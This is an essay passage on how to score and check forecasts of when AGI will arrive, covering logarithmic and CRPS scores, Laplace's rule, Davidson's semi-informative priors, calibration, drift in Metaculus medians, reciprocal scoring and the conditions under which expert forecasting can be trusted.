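Ana's best answer would be different under other scoring rules. If the prize were for naming the exact year, she would do best to choose one from her most likely period, 2027–2029. Squared error favours the mean, but she has no finite mean if she gives any probability to "never". The median is the best answer under one particular scoring rule, so if a competition doesn't publish its rule, entrants can reasonably submit their median, mean or most likely year.

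### Scoring the whole distribution

The size of a miss doesn't depend on how sure the forecaster was. Ana, with her wide spread, would miss by as much as someone certain of 2036. Two scores use the whole distribution, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both as strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to the date y on which the event happened, so a lower score is better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits, and each additional bit means the forecaster gave that date half the probability.

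The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecaster's cumulative curve, F, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the date of the event:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The score is in effect the Brier score for the question "has AGI arrived by date x?", added up over every possible x. It is measured in years, and for a forecaster who is certain of a single date, it equals the gap between that date and the actual one.

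Suppose AGI arrives ten years from now, and two hypothetical forecasters are compared with a uniform forecast of 1% a year for the next 100 years. Bea put 6% on each of the first 16 years and spread the other 4% over the remaining 84. Carl put 0.2% on each of the first 20 years and spread the other 96% over the remaining 80.

| Forecast | Probability of the true year | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
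| Bea | 6% | 4.1 bits | 1.6 years |
| Uniform | 1% | 6.6 bits | 24.3 years |
| Carl | 0.2% | 9.0 bits | 34.0 years |

Bea gave the true year six times the probability that the uniform forecast gave it, so she scores 2.6 bits better than the uniform forecast. Carl gave it a fifth of the uniform probability and scores 2.3 bits worse. An observer who had thought Bea's forecast and the uniform one equally credible should now favour hers at odds of six to one.

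A six-to-one ratio is real evidence, but luck could produce it. If all 100 years are equally likely, a bluffer who puts 6% on each of 16 randomly chosen years will include the true one 16% of the time and gain 2.6 bits over the uniform forecast. The other 84% of the time he loses 4.4 bits, because he left only 4% for the remaining 84 years. On average he does 3.3 bits worse than the uniform forecast. But among thousands of bluffers, hundreds will look like Bea after a single event, which puts numbers on the sceptic's second premise.

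CRPS also shows why an ignorant forecaster should give a distribution instead of a date. If all dates in the century are equally likely, forecasting a random date gives an average CRPS of 33 years, and forecasting the midpoint gives 25. A uniform forecast improves this to 16.7 solely by expressing the uncertainty.

CRPS and the logarithmic score can disagree. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that CRPS favours outcomes near the forecaster's median, however little probability the forecaster put there. A forecaster might think current methods will either produce AGI within ten years or fail, in which case it will take at least ninety. She puts half her probability on years 1–10, half on years 91–100 and none in between. If AGI arrives after 50 years, which she had ruled out, her CRPS is 21.7 years. If it arrives after five, which she thought quite likely, her CRPS is slightly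 worse, at 22.9 years. The logarithmic score correctly favours the outcome she thought likely, giving a penalty of 4.3 bits if AGI arrives after five years and an infinite penalty if it arrives after 50.

The paper recommends always including the logarithmic score. That seems right for AI timelines, where the distribution of opinion often has two peaks. I would also keep CRPS, because the logarithmic score gives no credit for probability placed close to the actual date.

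### Laplace's rule

A uniform distribution over a century is a weak baseline because its end date is arbitrary and it doesn't account for the decades in which researchers tried and failed to build AGI. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success from that record alone.

Assume that each year has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI and that, before anyone tried, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

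∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

The chance of 70 failures is therefore 1/71, and the chance of 70 + k failures is 1/(71 + k). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of no success in the next k years, after 70 years without one:

71/(71 + k)

This falls to one half when k = 71. People usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 2026 is the seventieth year and the median is 2097. The chance of arrival is 1 in 72 for 2027, 12% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2665. The calculation requires no knowledge of neural networks, and its median falls between the surveyed researchers' dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116).

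However, with no failures yet, the rule gives an absurd 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies the same reasoning to the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, and gets a 50% chance that it would collapse in its first year. Builders know the chance is far lower, and anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. The rule also gave only a 1.4% chance of the 70 years without AGI that followed.

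### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/m. After n failures, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + m), and the chance of no success in the next k trials is (n + m − 1)/(n + m − 1 + k). Laplace's rule is the case m = 2. Davidson calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses historical comparisons to set m but excludes evidence about how good AI systems are. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

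He takes m from four reference classes, or groups of comparable cases:

- **Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field.** He gives this class the most weight. Science has often reached such goals within decades, so he wants at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years of effort, which puts the first-trial probability at about 1/1000 or higher.
- **Technologies that transform work and society.** He counts two in 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Because technology now advances much faster than it did in antiquity, he estimates the chance of another at between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130 a year around 1957, and AGI can't be more likely than the whole class.
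- **Other technologies that scientists are now trying to build.** If each had a high chance, the method would predict far more breakthroughs than history has produced.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians had solved about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI and gives this class the least weight.

He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. Putting 70 failed years into his formula shows how much depends on that choice:

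| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI in 1957–2026 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 59% | 6% | 30% | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 81% | 3% | 17% | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1% | 6% | 3095 |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should only slightly reduce an estimate that started low. Someone who began with a 1/300 chance per year should now be at 1/370, so the long history of failure is weaker evidence against AGI than it sounds.

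Counting calendar years ignores how much work goes into each one. Davidson therefore also defines a trial in two other ways, as a fixed percentage increase in AI research effort or in the computing power used for the largest system. A typical scientific field grows by about 4% a year, and he assumes AI research grows by 11%, so each year of it counts as nearly three years in a typical field. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and data up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power.

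*Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the work, combines these versions and assigns some probability to AGI being impossible. Overall, he puts the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%). He adds that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would roughly halve the 2036 figure.

### Start dates, units and reference classes

All these baselines depend on disputable choices. Under Laplace's rule, the start date matters a lot. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives a median of 2053. Counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gives 2403. The start date matters less when the first-trial probability is lower. At 1/300, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.8% with a start in 2000 and 2.3% with a start in 1650.

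The result also depends on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of another decade without one is 2/3 if the past decade counts as one trial, but 11/21, or 52%, if it counts as ten yearly trials. Shorter trials bring the answer closer to 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using the limit as trials get shorter, where the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). The median is then exactly T years away, which for AGI means 2096 instead of 2097. With 70 years of data, the choice between monthly and yearly trials hardly matters, but it matters a lot near the start. Davidson found that Laplace's rule gave AGI an 83% chance in its first ten years with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. His own method avoids this because shortening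 the trial also requires lowering the first-trial probability.

Choosing a reference class is the most serious difficulty, because the choice largely determines the answer and nobody has a neutral way to make it. Davidson's reviewers suggested using ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would point to a much lower probability. He accepts that a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

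A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework, goes further and calls the framework "useless" because AI research had no clear-cut first trial. Davidson's mathematics offers a way to avoid this problem. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to a 50% chance of success within 299 years, so a person can choose the median directly without mentioning a first trial. But stating the central assumption as a median also makes it plain that the assumption is a strong one.

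Assuming a constant chance per trial is also unrealistic, since later researchers build on earlier work. Davidson tried models in which several steps must happen in sequence. After a few decades, these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his, but only because they contained no information about how many steps remained.

The framework's main weakness as a forecast is that it leaves out this information. It treats a year in which AI systems learned to do a day's programming the same as a year without progress. This is an advantage in a baseline, because anyone who claims to have learned something from AI progress should forecast better than a formula that ignores it.

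### Baselines for a timeline forecaster

A forecast of the arrival date should be compared with an ignorance prior whose start date, unit and first-trial probability the scorer fixes in advance. Otherwise, the scorer could change the result by choosing the baseline afterwards, as Ana's table shows. If AGI arrives in 2033, she easily beats both baselines, because she gave that year 5%, while Laplace's rule gave it 1.2% and the version with 1/300 gave it 0.26%. If AGI arrives in 2080, the result depends on the baseline, because the 0.25% she gave that year loses to Laplace's 0.46% but narrowly beats the other version's 0.21%.

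For questions with short deadlines, the natural baseline is a forecast of no change, which weather forecasters call persistence. In AI, this means predicting that the best score on a test will stay the same, or that AGI won't arrive this year. The AGI prediction has been right every year since 1956, so a forecaster gets little credit for agreeing with it. It will be wrong only once, in the year AGI arrives, and a logarithmic score would then give an infinite penalty to anyone who had stated it with certainty.

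In a field that moves quickly, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat on measured quantities. Forecasters should also have to beat a continuation of the recent trend, which takes no expertise to produce. Suppose the best score on a test rose from 20% to 40% last year. For next year, the no-change forecast is 40% and the straight-line trend forecast is 60%. If an expert predicts 55% and the result is 58%, she misses by 3 points and easily beats the no-change forecast, which misses by 18. But she loses to the trend forecast, which misses by 2.

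## Checking forecasts before the event happens

The sceptic's second premise is that an event that happens once cannot show who is skilled. Simple arithmetic supports this, because the date AGI arrives will provide very little evidence about any one forecaster's skill. But a forecast also covers the years that pass without AGI, and forecasters revise it many times, so observers can check its record for those years and its revisions before the event. These checks can expose some bad forecasters, though they cannot show that anyone has the date right.

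### One arrival and 32 milestones

Half of all events happen before a forecaster's median dates if her medians are calibrated, and all of them do if her dates are always far too late. If AGI arrives before her median date, this therefore favours the hypothesis that her dates are always far too late over the hypothesis that she is calibrated by only two to one.

Calibration is easier to check with more questions. With n independent questions, the share of events that come before a calibrated forecaster's medians is 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/n). The standard error is 50 percentage points for one question, 16 for ten and 5 for a hundred. If a forecaster's medians are too late, so that 70% of events come before them, the 20-point gap equals two standard errors at about 25 questions.

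AI milestones could supply these questions. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 narrow tasks in 2022 and 2023, and 32 independent questions would have a standard error of 9 points. But the milestones are not independent, because a better training method can bring many of them forward at once, and a shortage of chips can delay them all. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions carry about as much information as

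n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For 32 milestones and a correlation of 0.3, this is 32 ÷ 10.3, or about three. The standard error rises to 28 points. If 80% of the milestones came before their medians, the result would be 3.4 standard errors from 50% on the assumption of independence, but only 1.1 with the correlation. Adding milestones hardly helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

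The figure of 0.3 is illustrative, but even a correlation of 0.1 would leave the equivalent of fewer than eight independent questions. Forecasting errors about AI do seem to be correlated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected less progress than occurred.

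Correlation also matters when researchers count milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* compares the number of milestones reached with the range the forecasts implied. If each of 32 milestones had a 50% chance, the expected number would be 16. The standard deviation would be 2.8 if the milestones were independent and 9.1 if they had a correlation of 0.3, so 24 successes would be a clear failure of the forecasts in the first case but unremarkable in the second. Ten questions on unrelated subjects would test a forecaster's general calibration better than a hundred AI milestones, but they would be a weaker test of her knowledge of AI.

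### Scoring the years already passed

A forecaster who expected AGI early starts to lose points before it arrives. Suppose there is no AGI by the end of 2026. The logarithmic score of an unfinished forecast is −log S, where S is the probability that the forecaster gave to later dates, including "never". In bits, the penalties are:

| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2026 | Penalty if it has not arrived | Penalty if it has arrived |
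|---|---|---|
| 50% | −log₂ 0.5 = 1.00 | −log₂ 0.5 = 1.00 |
| 10% | −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 | −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 |
| 1% | −log₂ 0.99 = 0.01 | −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 |

Non-arrival is real but weak evidence for the second forecaster over the first. It lowers the first forecaster's log score by 0.85 bits more than the second's. An observer who had thought them equally credible should now favour the second at odds of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to one.

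Scoring each year separately doesn't increase the total penalty. Suppose the first forecaster reached her 50% by giving AGI a 13% chance of arriving in each of five years, provided it had not arrived already. Each year without AGI adds a penalty of 0.2 bits, for the same total of 1 bit.

This check already applies to some published forecasts. In July 2023, The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI, a less demanding target than full AGI, in January 2026. The question was still open in June 2026, so the forecast had lost 1 bit. A December 2024 forecast on the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a 25% chance by September 2025. The question was still open at the end of that month, so this forecast had lost 0.4 bits.

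Until AGI arrives, this check can only count against people who expected it early. Someone who gave AGI no chance before 2300 gets a perfect score every year until it arrives. A ranking made before then would therefore order forecasters by how late their dates were, whatever their reasons.

Leaving out unfinished questions creates the opposite bias. If a platform opens a hundred questions about dates and scores only those that have settled, it scores the events that came early, and the forecasters look too cautious. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* deals with this by going back to all 41 date questions about AI and asking how many the forecasters had expected to settle by then. For 11 of them, the forecasters had given a chance of at least 25%:

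| Chance given that the event would have happened | Questions | Events that had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

Based on the middle of each range, the forecasters expected about seven events, and four happened. According to the analysis, they were, if anything, somewhat overconfident that events would happen, but the evidence for this is weak. One of the events counted as not happening arguably did, which would raise the count to five. With 11 questions and any sizeable correlation between them, chance could easily produce a shortfall of two or three events.

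### Movement and uncertainty

A forecaster's revisions can look suspicious even before anyone knows the answer. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) use this idea to test whether someone is a Bayesian, meaning a person who revises beliefs according to the rules of probability. The test applies to a yes-or-no question, such as whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035. It uses two quantities: movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability, p, and uncertainty, which is p(1 − p). Uncertainty is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

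For a Bayesian, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose the probability changes from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

A Bayesian's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, so p − q is zero on average, and the whole expression is too.

Two coin tosses illustrate the result. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss then moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. This equals the initial uncertainty, 1/4 × 3/4.

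Now take an invented forecaster, Dora, who revises her chance of AGI by the end of 2035 four times in a year:

| Month | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | – | 0.2100 |
| April | 50% | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| July | 35% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| October | 55% | 0.0400 | 0.2475 |
| December | 40% | 0.0225 | 0.2400 |

Her movement is 0.125, but her uncertainty has risen by 0.03. She has changed her mind repeatedly and is less sure than when she started, as we would expect if she were overreacting to news.

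Still, one path proves little, because the equality holds only on average over all the news that might have come. Half the time, a Bayesian who watches the two coins moves more than her uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement is too much for a single path. By their formula, an observer could reject the idea that Dora is a Bayesian, at the usual 5% level, if her movement passed about 2.5, which would take 250 swings of ten points each. Their limit is conservative. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, the formula gives 2.69, but they believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. Dora's movement is far below either figure.

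Very little movement in a single path doesn't show whether a forecaster is updating correctly or ignoring the news. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he starts with a 50% chance of avoiding one, a Bayesian raises her estimate slightly each day without a gaffe until he wins, and her total movement is close to zero. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by a fixed deadline, then lowers it a little every uneventful month, can follow the same pattern downward.

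Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend pooling many paths, with a total movement of at least 3. A question that starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25 by the time it settles, so this takes about 12 such questions, and more if they start nearer 0% or 100%. Forecasts of AGI by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040 don't count as three questions, because they all concern the same event. The test works better on other subjects. In a set of nearly 300 geopolitical questions, the forecasts of more than three thousand people moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, so an organiser could measure this tendency on short questions before asking about AGI.

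*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will change their forecasts too much after weekly model releases and too little after a breakthrough. These two errors could cancel out in the total amount of movement in their forecasts.

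Noise is also a problem for platforms, where the people contributing to the combined forecast keep changing. Random error with a standard deviation of σ adds 2σ² to the expected movement at each reading. With weekly readings, a standard deviation of three percentage points would add only 0.0018 a week, but 0.18 over a hundred weeks, which is about as much as the total movement expected from a forecast that starts at 25%.

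*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a forecaster can rationally revise by one point in most weeks. The arithmetic supports this, because each one-point step adds only 0.0001 to movement. Someone who starts at 50% and moves only in such steps needs 2,500 of them, on average, to reach certainty. The test requires a record of all these changes, which most forecasters do not keep. *We need Git for AI Timelines* proposes a shared log in which each forecaster would store a full distribution, with reasons for every revision.

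Even a complete log would test only how people revise their forecasts. Someone who starts with a badly mistaken view of AI and updates it consistently will pass. Someone who stays at 50% until the question settles will also pass, because the final jump to 0% or 100% adds 0.25 to movement and subtracts 0.25 from uncertainty.

### Why median years drift

Published medians have moved a long way, and often in the same direction for years. 80,000 Hours found that all five of the groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI, which Anthony wrote, has one of the longest histories:

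| Date of forecast | Median | Distance from the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 years |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2 years |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | About 1 year |

The median year moved about 25 years earlier over three and a half years. It then stayed two years ahead of the current date for 18 months before moving earlier again.

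Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, has treated drift of this kind as a sign of poor reasoning. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, quotes him on watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". The complaint has some basis, because a forecaster who expects her probability to be higher next year should raise it now.

A rational forecast can still move in one direction nearly all the time, because only its average expected change has to be zero. A reader commenting on *Is Metaculus slow to update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and forecasting whether a zero will come up. The chance starts at 65%. It falls to 61% after one roll without a zero, then to 57% after two, and reaches 0% if none of the ten rolls is a zero. On the first day, the forecast will probably fall, but there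 is a one-in-ten chance that it will jump to 100%. The average of the two outcomes is 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 65%, which is the starting forecast.

The rule does not apply to a median year. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after k years is 0.95ᵏ, which falls to one half after 13.5 years, so at the end of 2026 her median is in 2040. If AGI has still not arrived ten years later and she has learned nothing else, her median will still be 13.5 years away, in 2050.

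Her probability for a fixed date obeys the rule throughout:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2036, if AGI has not arrived | End of 2036, if it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2040 | 2050 | – |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | 51% | 19% | 100% |

She gives a 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2036, in which case her probability will fall to 19%, and a 40% chance that it will have arrived, in which case it will rise to 100%. The average is 0.6 × 19% + 0.4 × 100%, or 51%, the figure she started with. Her median, however, moves about four months later on average in any one year, because it has a 95% chance of moving a year later and a 5% chance of jumping about 12.5 years earlier, to the date of arrival.

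This example fits the Metaculus record from December 2024 to June 2026. If the risk is constant and the median is two years away, the risk is about 29% a year, and a forecaster who believed this would see a 59% chance of 18 months passing without the event. So the median's steady move to later dates is not evidence that Metaculus forecasters reason badly.

Medians can also move earlier very quickly for good reasons. Imagine someone who thinks current methods will either produce AGI in about 2035 or fail, in which case AGI will come in about 2085. If she gives the first outcome a 45% chance, her median is 2085. Slightly encouraging news raises that chance to 55%, and her median jumps to 2035. Her median has moved by 50 years, but her chance of AGI by 2050 has risen by only ten percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin prove a related result about averages, which is that an observer who doesn't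 know how uncertain a forecaster is cannot call any path of her expected value irrational.

To test a series of date forecasts, an observer should convert it into probabilities that the event will happen by a fixed date. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, do this by tracking the probability that the forecast distribution places below a chosen threshold. The first forecast determines how much this probability should move in total, so too much or too little movement is a sign of a fault in the forecasting model. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) extends the idea to whole distributions and shows how to test their calibration from the revisions alone. Both methods need more than the median, which is often the only figure news reports give.

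Data from across Metaculus give little support to the claim that its forecasts update too slowly. *Is Metaculus slow to update* examined about a thousand yes-or-no questions to see whether a rise on one day predicted another rise the next. In most cases a rise predicted a small fall, as it would if the forecasts were slightly noisy. Only the questions with the most forecasters showed any momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, and the evidence for even this is not conclusive. But daily changes might not reveal slow learning about AI over several years.

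Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as one of the more robust signals in the field, because surveys, platforms and models all moved the same way. They add that they are rating the signal's consistency, not its accuracy. The shift probably means that forecasters saw a good deal of evidence for an earlier arrival. However, they all saw the same evidence, including the release of ChatGPT, so their agreement counts for less than it would among independent observers.

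A past shift in a forecast also doesn't justify expecting another. Anyone who extended the 2020–2023 Metaculus trend in a straight line would have expected weakly general AI before the end of 2023. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* warns that people who extrapolate their own changes of mind to an apparent endpoint may overshoot. The median for full AGI on Barnett's Metaculus question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to April 2033 a year later, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. By autumn 2026 it had moved back to November 2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also say in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they update in both directions.

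People sometimes claim credit when the crowd moves towards a date they gave years ago. Lewis shows why this is poor evidence of skill. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, an overconfident forecaster gives each 99%, and nine of them happen. As the evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards her on those nine questions, so she seems to have been ahead of it. But her Brier score is worse than the crowd's (0.098 against 0.090), because she lost more on the one failure than she gained on the nine successes. The arrival of AGI is only one question, so an overconfident forecaster may never have a failure that reveals her overconfidence.

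### Scoring forecasters against each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters by their agreement with other forecasters on questions that nobody can settle for decades, if ever. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into separate groups and pays each person according to how closely she predicts the other group's median forecast. If she expects that group to work hard and aim for the truth, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth.

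Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of the month. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group entered a random draw. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the medians were:

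| Group | Error of the middle forecast | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the middle forecast, rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy, and for the whole range it worked somewhat less well. Both groups did better than the control group, which is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. But the questions settled within four weeks, and the panel was more accurate than the people who had to match it, and neither condition is known to hold for AGI.

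The basic problem is that the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win a prize if they all agree. Once they all give the same answer, whichever it is, nobody gains by changing theirs. If everyone knows that at least one person always does the careful modelling, the others have to do it too. But this solution assumes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer, and they disagree about AGI.

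Private information is a second difficulty. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen results that make her expect AGI in 2030, and she thinks the other group will say 2047. To win the prize, she should answer 2047. In Karger and colleagues' model, if she also cares about being right, she gives a weighted average of the two years, which is about 2043 if the prize matters three times as much to her as being right. They propose using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for results that a company keeps secret.

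Shared bias is harder to fix. The model assumes that each person's information is correct on average, so that individual errors cancel out. If everyone makes the same mistake, the method rewards them for repeating it. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress more than any other expert group, so a prize for matching them would have rewarded forecasts that underestimated progress.

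The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest on threats to humanity, used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median of 2060 for advanced AI among the tournament's superforecasters and 2046 among its experts. The scores could reward people for predicting either median, but they could not show which was closer to the truth.

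Other methods of peer prediction (scoring people against each other's answers) try to reward honesty without rewarding conformity. In one that Karger and colleagues describe, each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. A person's score depends on the predictions of those who chose the same answer, so people with unusual opinions don't need to hide them. The proof that this encourages honest answers relies on strong assumptions about what people believe about each other, and the method doesn't protect against honest mistakes.

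*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. That seems the right use for it. An organiser could first score people on AI questions that settle within a year or two, then ask those who did best to predict one another's dates for AGI. The accuracy of the result would depend on whether skill at short-term questions carries over to forecasting AGI.

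## When experts can forecast and whether AI arrival qualifies

The sceptic's third premise is that AI experts lack the conditions under which people learn to forecast. Psychologists have identified these conditions by comparing professions in which experience improves judgement with professions in which it does not. Their work supports the premise for forecasts of the year in which AGI arrives, but much less for forecasts of next year's score on an AI test, because scores come out often and forecasters soon learn how far off they were. The best-known evidence that experts predict AI no better than laypeople is a study in which the two groups' predictions looked just alike, but the study contains an error that its authors have accepted.

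### What experts need

Early decision researchers tended to find that experts judged badly, while cognitive psychologists tended to find that they judged well. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the conflict to the experts each field had studied, and concluded that how well experts judge depends heavily on the task. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied people whose subject does not change, such as physicists.

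Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, known for his work on skilled intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The environment must be regular enough that what a person sees now is a reliable guide to what happens later, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, and masters learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over a decade or so of serious play. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players don't know the next card, but good moves reliably improve their chances.

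Experience improves forecasts only when events follow regular patterns and forecasters learn the outcomes. A roulette player learns the result of every bet within a minute but never gets better at predicting the wheel, because the results are random. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Chess has regularities to learn, but someone who played it by post and never heard who had won would not improve either.

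### Three forecasting tasks

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) condensed this research into ten features of tasks on which experts do well. The table applies their list to three forecasts about AI.

| Feature that helps experts | Next year's score on an AI test | A milestone five years away | The year AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing they judge stays the same | The test does, the AI systems do not | No | No |
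| They judge things, not behaviour | Mostly | Partly | Partly, since investors and governments affect the date |
| They agree on what they are judging | Yes | Yes, with written settlement criteria | No |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Often, from the recent trend | Less so | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Many times a year | A few times in a career | No |
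| Feedback is available | Within a year | After five years | Only when AGI arrives |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes, from past scores | Partly | Very little |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Decision aids are common | Yes, such as trend lines | Some | A few models without a track record |

Armstrong and Sotala considered only forecasts of when AI will arrive. They thought only one feature of this task was clearly favourable to expert forecasting, which was that people expect errors. They were unsure whether a forecast of human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour.

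The rows on repetition and feedback matter most. Over a 30-year career, a weather forecaster who works 250 days a year gets roughly 7,500 results. A researcher who forecasts 20 test scores a year gets about 600. If she makes one five-year forecast each year, she gets about 25, and because they overlap, covering only six separate five-year periods, a single surprise can make several of them wrong. She gets at most one result on the arrival of AGI.

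Delay also makes each result less useful. A five-year forecast that comes due in December 2026 was made in December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released. If the researcher finds that she was too cautious, she learns how she misjudged a field that has since changed a great deal.

Whether the environment is regular enough depends on how AGI will come about. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning progress through more work and money, from "insight", meaning progress through new ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making them takes much creative work. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They doubted that anyone could estimate when mathematicians would solve it, though its age suggested to them that a solution was not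 imminent. A proof made with AI settled it in November 2026.

Many people have predicted that AI will match humans once computers perform as many operations per second as a brain. This treats AGI as grind, a problem that steady work can solve without new insight. Armstrong and Sotala complain that the predictors often don't show that no new insight is needed. If AGI does need one, nobody knows what it is, so forecasting AGI is harder than forecasting when mathematicians will prove a conjecture they can already state.

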